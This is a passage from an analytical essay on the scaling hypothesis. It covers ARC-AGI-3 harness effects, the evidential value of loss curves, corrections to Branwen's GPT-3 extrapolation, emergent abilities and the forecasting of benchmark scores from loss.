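| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Both columns come from the same network, so its size can't explain the difference between them. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points higher with no reasoning effort in the adapter than at maximum effort in the standard harness. It also corrects a comparison, printed by many outlets including TNW, of Astra's 99.9 percent with the 7.8 percent of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, whose score came from the standard harness.

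OpenAI had already noticed the effect with Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how retaining reasoning and condensing conversations raised Sol's results. In one game, no frontier model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level, but Sol solved all six levels with both settings on.

Neither setting contains any knowledge of the games. They let the model keep its earlier work, which the network could already use. Their effect is a verified example of Branwen's warning that a poor result may come from the way people run a model, though a sceptic can take it as proof that engineering matters more than size. The 0.50 percent score in March therefore probably understated what the models of the time could do, and some of the apparent leap may be due to measurement. The rise to 62.7 percent on the standard harness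 is the safer figure because it doesn't depend on OpenAI's features.

That rise still reflects several causes. Newer systems were larger, and developers had also trained them with reinforcement learning and let them reason for longer before answering. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* plots individual models at several levels of reasoning, and their scores typically rise with more reasoning and then level off. *ARC Prize 2025* describes the theme of that year's progress as refinement loops, in which a program uses feedback to improve an answer step by step. Chollet can therefore say that pretraining did stall and that other methods passed his tests. Supporters of the hypothesis can answer that these methods worked on top of very large pretrained networks, and that nobody had to build a module for grids or games.

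Very small models complicate both accounts. The Tiny Recursive Model, which won ARC Prize's paper prize for 2025, has about 7 million parameters, roughly 1/25,000 as many as GPT-3. It scored about 45 percent on ARC-AGI-1 and 8 percent on ARC-AGI-2. Another prize-winner, CompressARC, had no pretraining. It trained on one puzzle at a time to find a short description of that puzzle, and solved 20 to 34 percent of ARC-AGI-1. This is close to Sutskever's idea that compression leads to understanding, but without the huge corpus. In September 2026 the company Cognizant reported about 76 percent on ARC-AGI-1's public tasks for a 75-million-parameter model, which it trained and tested in a little over four hours on a single processor. The designers had built the two-dimensional layout of the grids into the model.

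These results show that a network need not be giant to do well on such puzzles, which few supporters of scaling dispute. They also weaken ARC-AGI-1 as a measure of general intelligence, because a narrow system built for the format can solve most of it. The advantage of such systems shrinks quickly on harder tasks. Cognizant's model scored about 17 percent on ARC-AGI-2, where general-purpose systems had passed 90 percent two months earlier.

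Astra's notes also offer some support for Marcus. ARC Prize found that the model recorded each game in a compact algebraic shorthand, with symbols for objects, rules and planned moves. In a separate trial where it could run code, it wrote small programs for particular games, including a maze solver and a model of moving guards. Marcus has said that networks lack explicit symbols and rules, but he expected engineers to have to supply them, and here the network produced its own.

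To separate the effect of size from that of method, researchers would have to train models of different sizes by one recipe and give them all the same test in the same harness, as they do when they fit a scaling law. A leaderboard that compares different companies' products can't do this. ARC Prize said at the launch of ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score would not prove AGI, and it does not call Astra an AGI, because the games, unlike the world, are closed and predictable. It is now considering tests of open-ended innovation. If it publishes in advance which scores it expects from larger models, and why, those tests could also meet Rushing and Gomez-Lavin's demand.

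## Whether a falling loss curve is evidence for the hypothesis

A loss curve isolates the effect of size better than a leaderboard does, and supporters of the scaling hypothesis often cite these curves as evidence for it. Branwen did so in 2020, after OpenAI extended its curve with GPT-3.

OpenAI's GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), describes eight models with between 125 million and 175 billion parameters, each trained on 300 billion tokens. It plots their losses with those of six smaller models, the smallest with 100,000 parameters. The power law that Kaplan and colleagues had found continued for two more orders of magnitude in compute, with "only a slight (if any) departure". The exponent was 0.048, so ten times the compute reduced the loss by about a tenth.

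A developer who trusts this curve knows roughly how much compute the next improvement in loss will take, and the curve shows no plateau over the range OpenAI measured. Whether the curve is also evidence that larger networks become more intelligent depends on what else could have produced it.

### What the curve counts against

Evidence favours one view over another if it was more probable on the first view than on the second. Suppose that, before GPT-3, someone was undecided between the scaling hypothesis and two rivals: that larger networks only record finer statistical detail, and that the gains from scale are about to stop. The percentages below are invented, but the calculation is standard. It multiplies each view's starting probability by the chance of a smooth loss curve on that view, then rescales the results to add up to 100 percent.

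| View | Probability before | Chance of a smooth curve on this view | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling hypothesis | 20% | 90% | 31% |
| Only finer statistical detail | 40% | 90% | 62% |
| Gains are about to stop | 40% | 10% | 7% |

The smooth loss curve makes the scaling hypothesis more probable, but only because it makes one rival view less probable. The hypothesis is still half as probable as the view that networks record finer detail, because a smooth curve was equally likely under both. Further points on the same curve would raise the hypothesis's probability to 33 percent at most.

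The view that gains from scaling were about to stop was credible in 2020. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Branwen admits that several large models released before GPT-3 had made him think the curves were already bending, and that further scaling might be hard to justify by about 100 billion parameters. GPT-3 had nearly twice that many and its loss was still on the trend, so he was right to change his mind about the bend. But the result gave no reason for critics to change their minds if they already expected the loss to keep falling without the models understanding anything.

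A plateau would have been ambiguous too. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that their laws for compute and data would cross at a loss of about 1.7 nats per token. They suggested that a model at that point might have extracted all the reliable information in the text, so a plateau there could mean that the model had succeeded. A plateau well above the entropy of the text would count against the hypothesis, but nobody knew that entropy in 2020.

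### Why the rival predicts the same curve

Random-feature models also produce smooth power laws, though they contain nothing that could count as understanding. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) describes a closely related case, the linearised network. This is an approximation to a real network in which training changes how much weight each feature gets but not the features themselves. Linearised networks also have scaling laws, yet Branwen's account of how shallow solutions give way to deeper ones can't apply to them, because they never form new features.

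Simon and colleagues report that the linear approximation of a neural network often overestimates how many examples the real network needs. For some problems with a simple hidden structure, mathematicians have proved that real networks need fewer examples than the approximation because they learn features that match that structure. Comparing the loss curves of the two can therefore be more informative than looking at either curve alone.

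Researchers could test the hypothesis by training deliberately limited learners, such as a linearised network or a model that sees only the last few words, on the same text as a full network. They would then find out where each limited learner levels off or falls behind. If the full network keeps improving well past that point, it must be using something the limited learners lack. That could still be a larger store of facts, so the researchers would also need test questions that can't be answered by recalling facts.

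Another experiment would match models by loss instead of size. One network could train on narrow data and another on varied data until both had the same loss on a neutral text. On Branwen's account, the network trained on varied data should do better on unfamiliar problems, because variety makes shallow solutions fail. If both networks did equally well on those problems across many such pairs, that would be evidence against this part of his account.

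*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* raises a version of the same worry, that a lower loss might come only from modelling "spurious details" of the training text. It answers that performance also improved across a broad range of language tasks. This counts against the idea that networks learn only quirks of their corpus, but a network that stored more facts and phrases would also improve on many of those tasks.

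The effect of examples in the paper's tests is somewhat better evidence. OpenAI tested each model with no examples of a task in its prompt, with one, and with several, and the benefit of examples often grew with model size. If larger models only stored more text, this pattern would have no obvious explanation. But examples can also just show what form the answer should take. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, GPT-3 scored 76 percent with no examples, 73 percent with one and 86 percent with several. The paper attributes part of the benefit to format, since without examples nothing in the prompt indicates that the answer must be a single final word.

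### What the hypothesis adds to the curve

The scaling hypothesis also gives some support to the scaling laws. A fitted curve doesn't explain why the next model should lie on it. If text contains deeper regularities that would improve prediction, and larger networks can find them, the loss should keep falling after networks have learned the easy patterns. The hypothesis also gives people a reason to care whether the loss keeps falling.

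The scaling hypothesis doesn't predict an exponent or even require the loss to follow a power law. It could still be true if the loss fell in uneven steps, or so slowly that nobody could afford the next improvement.

Whether the hypothesis matters in practice therefore depends on the exponent. At 0.048, a thousand times the compute lowers the loss by 28 percent, while at 0.01 the same reduction would take about 250 trillion times the compute. Both exponents are compatible with Branwen's claim about where intelligence comes from, but only the larger one would give a company reason to act on it.

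### The comparison with Kepler and Boyle

Simon and colleagues compare scaling laws to the laws of Kepler, Boyle and others, which scientists found in measurements before they could explain them. The comparison fits the laws themselves. Kepler's third law is even a power law, since a planet's year grows as the 1.5 power of its distance from the sun. Jupiter is 5.2 times as far from the sun as the Earth is, so its year lasts 5.2 to the power 1.5, or 11.9, Earth years.

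Newton's theory gives this exponent. For a circular orbit of radius r around a sun of mass M, the pull of gravity on a planet of mass m is GMm/r², where G is a constant. Keeping the planet on its circle once every T years takes a force of 4π²mr/T². Setting the two equal gives

T² = 4π²r³/(GM)

so T grows as r to the power 1.5. If gravity weakened with the cube of distance instead of the square, the exponent would be 2 and Jupiter's year would last 27 Earth years. Newton's theory could have failed this test, so passing it was strong evidence.

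Boyle's law has a similar explanation. At a fixed temperature, halving the volume of a gas doubles its pressure. In the kinetic theory, a gas consists of moving molecules, and halving the volume puts twice as many of them near each part of the wall. They move as fast as before, so twice as many hit that part each second. Roberts and Yaida (2021), in *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory*, describe how James Clerk Maxwell, Ludwig Boltzmann and Josiah Willard Gibbs developed this kind of reasoning into statistical mechanics, which derives the behaviour of heat and gases from the motion of the smallest parts of matter. Roberts and Yaida credit its detailed predictions with persuading most scientists that atoms exist.

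Kaplan and colleagues also compared their formulas to the gas laws, and hoped that someone would find the underlying "statistical mechanics". The scaling hypothesis can't provide that theory. Nobody can derive Kaplan's exponent of 0.050 from the claim that large, simple networks become intelligent, as one can derive Kepler's exponent from Newton's theory. Theories about the structure of data and the width and depth of networks are better candidates, but they are incomplete. Simon and colleagues, who argue that a scientific theory of deep learning is emerging, concede that no existing framework reliably predicts the exponents in advance across realistic settings. A successful derivation may not involve the concept of intelligence.

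Deriving the right law does not show that a theory has the right mechanism. In 1687 Newton derived Boyle's law by assuming that a gas consists of stationary particles that repel their neighbours with a force inversely proportional to the distance between them. Real gases turned out not to work that way, and scientists needed evidence beyond Boyle's law to choose between stationary and moving particles. Several theories of scaling all lead to a power law, so choosing between them also requires other evidence.

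The philosopher Nancy Cartwright discussed this kind of inference in *How the Laws of Physics Lie* (1983). She distinguished phenomenological laws, which describe what happens under particular conditions, from the more general laws that physicists use to explain them. She thought phenomenological laws were often more accurate, because general laws idealise in order to cover more cases. She accepted that scientists can infer a cause from its effects, but not that a theory must be true because it would explain a lot.

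A scaling law is phenomenological in Cartwright's sense, and engineers can rely on it without explaining why it holds. Her distinction fits the scaling hypothesis less well, since the hypothesis is not a law with an equation, but it does claim that pressure to predict causes understanding. One of her examples shows what good evidence for a cause can look like. Around 1910 the physicist Jean Perrin compared several independent ways of counting the molecules in a given amount of a substance, and they gave nearly the same number. Researchers have no comparable number for understanding that they could measure in several ways and check against the loss.

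### Branwen's extrapolation

Branwen used the curve and the hypothesis together in a calculation about GPT-3's successors. He took the formula from the GPT-3 results, with compute C in petaflop/s-days:

L = 2.57 × C^−0.048

Gwern Branwen used a scaling law to calculate that GPT-3's 3,640 petaflop/s-days of compute would give a loss of 1.73, and that a thousand times as much compute would give 1.24. He estimated GPT-2's loss at about 3.3 and concluded that GPT-3 had halved it. He then asked what another fall of about 30 percent would bring, if halving the loss had brought so much new ability.

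The arithmetic is correct, but the comparison with GPT-2 mixes two units. Branwen started from GPT-2's perplexity of about 10, which is equivalent to choosing among 10 equally likely tokens, and took the logarithm to base 2 to get 3.3 bits. The GPT-3 formula is almost certainly in nats. Kaplan and colleagues measured loss in nats, and their own compute formula gives 1.76 for GPT-3, which would be about 2.5 in bits. In nats, GPT-2's loss is about 2.30, the natural logarithm of 10. Their formula for model size gives the same figure for GPT-2's 1.5 billion parameters.

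The loss therefore fell by about a quarter rather than a half, from about 2.30 to 1.73 nats. Perplexity came closer to halving, falling from 10 to about 5.6, so the typical probability GPT-3 assigned to the right token rose from about 10 percent to 18 percent.

Even this comparison is rough, because the two losses come from different text. GPT-2's loss is for web pages linked from Reddit. Only 22 percent of GPT-3's training mixture was such pages, while 60 percent was filtered pages from a general web crawl and the rest was books and Wikipedia. *The Pile* (2021) provides a better check, because it reports scores for both models on the same collections of text, in bits per byte. A byte is about one character of English.

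| Text | Largest GPT-2 | Largest GPT-3 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pages linked from Reddit | 0.917 | 0.624 | 32% |
| General web pages | 0.936 | 0.707 | 24% |
| Wikipedia | 0.966 | 0.595 | 38% |
| Mathematics questions | 2.438 | 2.023 | 17% |
| Whole collection | 1.047 | 0.718 | 31% |

The loss fell by between a quarter and a third on web pages and on the collection as a whole. It fell more on Wikipedia, which was in GPT-3's training data. Of the collection's 22 parts, it fell least on mathematics questions. Arbitrary numbers in a question are hard for any model to predict, however well it can calculate, so this result is weaker evidence against the hypothesis than it seems.

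### The missing floor

The formula's other fault is that it has no term for irreducible loss. Branwen knew the trend would have to end, and he made his estimate conditional on it continuing for about three more orders of magnitude. GPT-3 had already used more than a third of the compute by which Kaplan and colleagues expected their laws to fail, and Branwen's imagined successor would use 364 times that limit.

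DeepMind's formula, with the constants from Besiroglu and colleagues' refit, shows how much the floor matters. It predicts a loss of 2.01 nats for a model with GPT-3's size and training data. With a thousand times the compute, divided well between parameters and tokens, the predicted loss is 1.87, a fall of 7 percent instead of 28 percent. Differences in text and tokens can't explain a gap that large.

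A 7 percent fall in total loss would still cut GPT-3's reducible loss by nearly three quarters, from 0.19 to 0.05 nats. Kaplan and colleagues had suggested that distance from the floor might be a more meaningful measure than total loss, and that even a small reduction in it could greatly improve quality. The same model could therefore look slightly better or much better, depending on whether the measure includes the irreducible loss.

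### The distance to human level

In a footnote, Branwen guessed that GPT-3's loss was about twice a person's, which would put human level at a loss of about 0.86. By his formula, reaching that level would take 2.2 million times GPT-3's compute. He called this extrapolation irresponsible, and the result is very sensitive to the starting guess. If GPT-3's loss were 1.5 times a person's, reaching human level would take about 4,700 times GPT-3's compute.

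The guess also relied on comparisons of perplexity. Halving perplexity subtracts 0.69 nats from the loss rather than halving it. That would lower GPT-3's loss from 1.73 to 1.04 nats per token, which the formula predicts at about 40,000 times the compute. Branwen's two figures for human performance are also inconsistent. One is a loss of 0.86 nats per token, or 0.29 bits per character at 4.3 characters per token, the average in Kaplan and colleagues' data. The other, given elsewhere in the essay, is about 0.7 bits per character. GPT-3's loss of 1.73 nats per token is 0.58 bits per character, which is already better than the second figure.

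One of his sources was an estimate that people have a perplexity of 12 on a standard set of sentences. Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, traced it to a study in which people rated how human various sentences seemed but did not predict anything. The researchers fitted a curve to the ratings of some weak language models and extrapolated it a long way to get a "human" perplexity.

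Shlegeris and colleagues asked 60 participants to read web text one token at a time and name the most likely next token. The participants were right on 29 percent of their 18,530 guesses, compared with 56 percent for GPT-3. Even a model with only 125 million parameters beat every participant. Seven people made more than 500 guesses each, which took about five hours, and still scored between 26 and 32 percent.

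Naming the most likely token doesn't measure loss, so the researchers also had 54 people judge which of two tokens was more likely to be the real continuation and say how confident they were. From 1,640 judgments, they estimated that people have a higher perplexity than the smallest GPT-2. This estimate is less certain because some participants found the scoring confusing, they could choose from only 11 levels of confidence, and people are poor at giving accurate probabilities. Splitting text into tokens may also have put people at a disadvantage, and the gap in the guessing game shrank considerably when the researchers counted only whole words.

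Even with these reservations, the results make it unlikely that GPT-3 was still far behind people at predicting ordinary web text. They also weaken the idea that human-level loss would indicate human-level intelligence. The smallest GPT-2 apparently predicted better than people, although people write more coherently. Shlegeris and colleagues explain that a predictor has to weigh every plausible continuation, while a writer only has to find a good one. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) adds that models may predict better because they store more general knowledge than people, and that a good predictor can still be a poor planner.

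### Which of his conclusions survive

The estimates of 1.24 and 2.2 million do not hold, and neither does the claim that GPT-3 halved GPT-2's loss. Correcting that claim helps Branwen's argument in one way, though. If GPT-3's new abilities came with a fall in loss of only a quarter, then small improvements in loss can accompany larger changes in ability than he thought.

His observation that the trend had not bent by GPT-3 also holds, including beyond the kind of text GPT-3 was trained on. *The Pile* found that the GPT-3 models improved steadily with size across its whole collection of text, without visible diminishing returns, though OpenAI had not confirmed the sizes of the models tested.

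Branwen concluded that somebody should train much larger models. He thought models with trillions of parameters might cost between $10 million and $100 million, a small sum by the standards of large scientific projects. His conclusion didn't require the loss to reach any particular value, but it assumed that further improvements would be worth having. He based that assumption on what GPT-3 could do, because the loss curve contained no information about abilities.

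## Whether lower loss tells us what a model can do

Scaling laws predict only loss, so supporters of the scaling hypothesis need a link between loss and ability. A theory can supply this link by definition. For instance, *A Limit Theory of Foundation Models* (Shu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) measures intelligent behaviour by how well a model performs on new data, then derives scaling laws for that measure. But it takes experiments to find out whether a model with lower loss is also better at adding, translating or programming.

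Lower loss may not tell us what a model can do, even though test scores and loss both come from the probabilities the model gives to tokens. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) point out in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* that a test score depends on the model's loss on particular answers, while the pretraining loss averages over every token of every document. The answer to a test question may resemble very few of those documents, so the average can fall while the loss on that answer stays the same or rises.

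### Abilities that appeared at a certain size

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) plotted models' published test scores against their training compute. On many tasks, scores stayed near chance over a wide range of sizes and then rose well above it. The common definition of an emergent ability comes from this paper. In some of its examples, the points at which scores began to rise were far apart.

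| Ability | Model that first showed it | Parameters | Training compute (operations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight-digit addition, after further training to write out the steps | LaMDA (Google) | 40 million | 8.9 × 10¹⁹ |
| Three-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² |
| Four- and five-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| MMLU exam questions | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
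| Judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | PaLM (Google) | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

Supporters of the hypothesis can point to the word-meaning test. The largest GPT-3 did no better than chance on it when given one example. OpenAI suggested that the model's design or training objective might be the cause, and proposed training a model of similar size that reads text in both directions. PaLM, which used about eight times GPT-3's compute, later passed the test without that change. Branwen's essay leads one to expect this kind of outcome, though no loss curve had indicated when it would happen.

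The thresholds also depend on factors other than model size. A tiny LaMDA model that had learned to write out its steps could add longer numbers than a GPT-3 model trained with thousands of times as much compute. On 14 tasks from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance, while GPT-3 and a LaMDA model with 137 billion parameters did not. Wei and colleagues suggest that part of the reason may be PaLM's training data, which had more code and more languages than LaMDA's.

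### How scoring can produce a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that these jumps came mostly from the way researchers scored the answers. Suppose a model gets each token of an answer right with probability p, independently of the other tokens. It then gets a whole answer of L tokens right with probability p^L. For a ten-token answer, this gives:

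| Probability of each token being right | Loss per token, nats | Average number of wrong tokens | Completely correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.70 | 0.36 | 3 | 2.8% |
| 0.80 | 0.22 | 2 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 1 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 90% |

If a test gives credit only when every token of the answer is right, a model whose per-token accuracy rises from 0.50 to 0.70 seems to have barely improved, while one that goes from 0.90 to 0.99 seems to have improved sharply. Counting wrong tokens instead shows steady progress throughout.

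Schaeffer and colleagues tested this by having four models of the GPT-3 family multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. Scores on the longer answers jumped with model size when the researchers required the exact answer, but improved smoothly when they counted how many tokens of the same outputs needed correcting. They also generated more test questions, because a model that is right once in a thousand attempts will score zero on a hundred-question test nine times out of ten. With the larger test, even the smallest model did better than chance.

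Schaeffer and colleagues then looked at BIG-Bench, where researchers had used 39 scoring methods. Two methods accounted for more than 92 percent of the abilities that others had labelled emergent. One requires an exact match, and the other gives a point only if the model assigns the correct option the highest probability. For LaMDA, whose outputs were public, the jumps on multiple-choice tasks disappeared when Schaeffer and colleagues scored the model's probabilities instead. They also created apparent emergence in image networks, where nobody had reported it, by choosing a strict enough measure.

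### What the scoring argument leaves open

The argument explains why a smooth change in a model can look sudden, but the change still matters. A sum with one wrong digit is still wrong, and one wrong character is enough to break many programs, so someone who wants to use the model cares about the last column of the table.

The formula also depends on each token being right or wrong independently of the others, which Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge isn't true. If a model gets either every digit right or every digit wrong, a per-token accuracy of 0.90 gives 90 percent correct answers rather than 35 percent.

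A more serious gap is that the argument assumes the loss on the answer's own tokens falls smoothly with scale. Scaling laws show this for the average loss over a corpus, but the loss on one kind of answer could behave differently. Wei and colleagues had already measured the loss on answers in six BIG-Bench tasks with apparent jumps in score, and found that it improved even in small models that still scored near chance. But they add that this didn't let them predict the scale at which scores would rise.

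Long answers can't be the whole explanation either, because some jumps occur on multiple-choice questions, where the answer is a single letter. Du and colleagues tested models on MMLU and on C-Eval, a Chinese set of exam questions, and still found a threshold when they measured the probability each model gave to the correct option. They also used the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities of all the options, so lower is better. This score improved before the threshold, but only because the models became less confident in wrong answers, without learning anything about the right ones. It moved towards 0.75, the score a model gets on a four-option question by giving every option 25 percent.

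### Equal loss and equal scores

Du and colleagues' main experiment offers some of the strongest evidence that loss tracks ability. They trained more than 30 models, ranging from 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, with the same tokenizer and network design. They tested each model on 12 sets of questions, including general knowledge, reading comprehension, exams and mathematical word problems.

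Three of the models, with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, were tested about every 43 billion tokens during training on up to 3 trillion tokens. Plotted against loss, the scores for all three sizes lay on the same curve. A small model trained for a long time and a large model trained briefly did equally well once they had the same loss. On eight of the tests, scores rose steadily from the start, with rank correlations between −0.95 and −0.996, where −1 would mean that every fall in loss came with a higher score. On the other four, all exams or word problems, scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2 nats and then climbed.

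The scaling hypothesis needs something like this to be true. If size affected ability independently of loss, or if models with equal losses had quite different abilities, a falling loss would be a poor guide to what a model had learned. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) reports a similar result for much smaller models, of 14 to 600 million parameters. Some had trained on the same text several times and others on paraphrases, but on every task the performance of all the models followed a single curve when plotted against their loss on held-out text.

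The same experiment shows why a close relation between loss and scores may still be useless for forecasting. Du and colleagues also trained 28 smaller models from scratch, with up to 6 billion parameters and 500 billion tokens. All of them scored close to chance on the four harder tests. Someone who had only these models would have expected scores to stay near chance as loss fell further. The threshold of 2.2 also can't be applied to other models, because its value depends on the corpus and how the text is split into tokens. Du and colleagues say there is no guarantee that further thresholds exist at lower losses.

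### Where loss is a poor guide

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), Lourie, Hu and Cho re-examined 46 tests from an earlier study by Gadre and colleagues. They counted a test as predictable if the scores lay close to a straight line after a standard transformation of the loss. Only 18 of the 46, or 39 percent, met this condition. On the others, the scores jumped, fluctuated too much, rose and then fell, got worse as the loss improved, or showed no trend.

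Scale may have helped on more than 39 percent of the tests, because a test on which scores stay flat and then jump counts as unpredictable here, even though larger models do better on it. The result is a stronger objection to forecasting than to the idea that larger models become more capable.

Lourie and colleagues also found that the choice of held-out text could reverse a comparison. They measured the loss of models trained on two corpora, C4 and RedPajama, both on ordinary web text and on code in a hundred programming languages. On a test of conversational question answering, the RedPajama models seemed to do better than the C4 models at a given loss on web text, but worse at a given loss on code. Neither comparison is obviously the right one. A model may predict code well because its corpus contained a lot of code, and that needn't help it answer questions in a conversation about a story.

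Even the details of a test can affect how its scores change with loss. Lourie and colleagues compared two studies that shared ten tests. On a test of common sense, scores followed a clean trend in one study and an irregular one in the other, which used fewer answer choices. On another test, one set of models showed no trend, probably because their losses covered too small a range.

Other failures are harder to attribute to the set-up. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites translation research in which loss kept falling while translation quality got worse, and models with identical pretraining losses that performed quite differently on later tasks. Du and colleagues argue that earlier findings of the second kind mostly concern models trained further on each task, whereas they only prompted their own models.

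Most of this evidence is consistent with a narrow claim, that models with equal losses have equal abilities if they were trained on the same data. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026), which has the same lead author as the 2025 study, relies on this principle. It cites work by Mayilvahanan and colleagues which found that the principle holds across changes in size, design and even tokens. Models trained on the same data can therefore all lie on one curve relating loss to ability, but the shape of that curve may be hard to predict. Many of the irregular trends in the 2025 study came from models with the same training and held-out data.

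Some of the irregularity may also come from careless training of small models. The 2026 study found no scaling law for loss among its small models with 4 or 16 combinations of settings per model size, but found an accurate one with 256. Such errors carry over into any forecast of test scores based on loss.

### Forecasting a score

Researchers usually forecast a test score by fitting one curve from compute to loss and another from loss to score. Several recent studies replace the average loss with something more specific, which suggests that the average leaves out information that matters for predicting scores. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a version that uses the loss on the test questions themselves. *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026) needed the losses on more than 200 separate held-out collections to fit test scores accurately. *Neural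 Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trains a second network to predict scores from the losses on individual tokens.

OpenAI predicted GPT-4's pass rate on coding problems directly from compute. It left out problems that the small models never solved, because no one can tell from a series of zeros when a score will rise or how fast.

van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, found a way to get information from models that score close to zero. They make the test easier by degrees. In one version, the prompt includes part of a worked solution. In another, a stronger model that has seen the solution influences each token the weaker one chooses. A model that almost never solves a problem alone may solve it with enough help, and the help it needs shrinks as models grow. They fit one formula to all the results:

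accuracy = max(F, B + (A − B) × σ(β₁C + β₂H + β₃))

C is the logarithm of the training compute, H is the amount of help, and σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. F is the lowest score any model gets, and B and A are the lower and upper ends of the S-curve. Because C and H are added together, a given amount of help has the same effect on the score as multiplying compute by a given factor. Setting H to zero gives a forecast of a larger model's score without help.

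The formula was tested on Delphi, a series of open models trained with the same data recipe, using GSM8K, a set of math word problems. Without help, Delphi models trained with fewer than 10²² operations solved at most 2 percent of the problems. Fitted only to models trained with up to 10²⁰ operations, the formula predicted the score of a model with a thousand times more compute to within 3 percentage points. That model scored 25.9 percent. An ordinary curve fitted to the unaided scores of the same small models gave a prediction 13 points too low.

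Across several families of models and three sets of problems, forecasting with hints reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3. In one case, an ordinary curve fitted to two small models predicted a score of nearly 100 percent for a model that scored 12 percent, while the forecast with hints was 3 points off.

These results keep the score people care about, and they suggest that at least some abilities that seem to appear suddenly grow gradually. But van Adrichem and colleagues predicted the scores of models that already existed, so they could have adjusted their method after seeing how well it worked. The forecasts for Delphi also needed several training runs at most sizes. With only one run at each size, the average error rose from 3.3 points to 10.2. Hints based on worked solutions require problems that somebody has already solved, which excludes some of the abilities people most want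 to forecast.

The study also found that a model's loss on a task could be a poor guide to its ability at that task. It used loss on correct worked solutions to rank seven models with very low scores on a mathematics competition and, separately, another seven with very low scores on very hard exam questions. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with the true ranking and 0 is chance, the rankings by loss scored 0.33 for the competition and −0.05 for the exam. The models in each group were hard to rank because they were nearly equal in ability, but counting correct answers over a few attempts ranked them more accurately.

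### Web text and the skills people want

Even a reliable relation between loss and ability might not help a developer who wants abilities that are rare in the training text. Developers first trained language models on web pages because web pages were plentiful, but they wanted models that could write programs, solve mathematical problems and do research. At first, getting better at predicting web pages also helped with these tasks, because a model that can barely write a sentence needs much the same skills for both. As models improve, their loss can fall without much improvement at these tasks, because rare skills contribute so little to the average loss.

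Suppose knowing a method of proof helps a model predict one token in 100,000, and knowing the standard wording of cookie notices helps it predict one in a thousand. If both reduce the loss on each of those tokens by the same amount, learning the notices lowers the average loss a hundred times as much, so training pushes the model correspondingly harder towards learning them. A model that predicts web text better should still be slightly better at mathematics, but improving its mathematics this way may take a very long time.

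Text that is hard for people to understand may be easy for a model to predict. A mathematics textbook uses words in a regular way, and each line of a proof limits what can come next, so a model that follows the argument may predict much of it easily. A blog can be harder to predict because it has odd word choices, sudden changes of subject and names of people who appear nowhere else. High loss can therefore come from trivial details, and a model's average loss depends heavily on how much of this kind of text the test collection contains.

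This argument shares a premise with Branwen's claim that the last bits are the deepest, which is that the most valuable skills hardly affect the average loss. Branwen concludes that developers should keep lowering the loss, because reasoning would help with the remaining errors. The conclusion of this argument is that they should change the training text so that the skills they want affect many more of its tokens.

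Du and colleagues' results give Branwen some support. Their models started to answer exam questions and word problems once the average loss on mixed text fell to a certain level, which was the same for every model size. Other comparisons favour changing the data. Du and colleagues mention that Meta's LLaMA-13B beat GPT-3 on MMLU with less compute and a thirteenth of the parameters, which they attribute to more training text and better filtering. PaLM's success on the 14 BIG-Bench tasks may have a similar cause.

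The two views can both be right, because each further bit of loss reduction could add more ability, as Branwen claims, but not enough to justify what a developer would pay for the compute. According to the refitted Chinchilla formula, ten times the compute removes about a third of the reducible loss. Starting from Chinchilla, the first tenfold increase would lower the loss by about 0.05 nats, the next by 0.035 and the one after that by 0.023. For every tenfold increase to bring the same gain in ability, each hundredth of a nat would have to add 1.5 times as much ability as it did one step earlier.

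The argument about rare skills weakens the case for using loss on web text to measure progress towards general intelligence. It doesn't refute the scaling hypothesis, because the hypothesis requires varied data but no particular content.

### A forecast that could settle the matter

Researchers could test Branwen's claim by training a series of models on one unaltered web corpus and recording how much their mathematics scores rise for each hundredth of a nat that the loss falls. This gain should grow as the loss falls if the last reductions in loss require the deepest understanding, and shrink if the remaining loss consists mostly of names and habits of style. The test would need problems of widely varying difficulty, because scores stop rising once a model can solve nearly all of them.

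A preregistered forecast, of the kind Rushing and Gomez-Lavin recommend, would be better evidence than a curve fitted afterwards. Researchers would specify an ability that the small models lack, how they would test and score it, and the loss on a fixed text at which the score should pass a certain level. They would also give a margin of error, so that everyone could agree on whether the forecast had failed. One success could be luck, so they would need to do this for many abilities and publish the failures too. They could also make forecasts from compute alone and from the loss on the task's own text, to see whether the loss on general text adds any predictive information.

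A forecast for Delphi by Held (2026) came fairly close to this. According to van Adrichem and colleagues, Held used the relation between loss and score in other developers' models to forecast the largest model's score, even though the smaller models in the series still scored at chance. This method works only if another developer's model already has the ability. If no model has it yet, researchers would have to estimate the threshold from partial successes, as in the work with hints, or from a theory of what the task requires.

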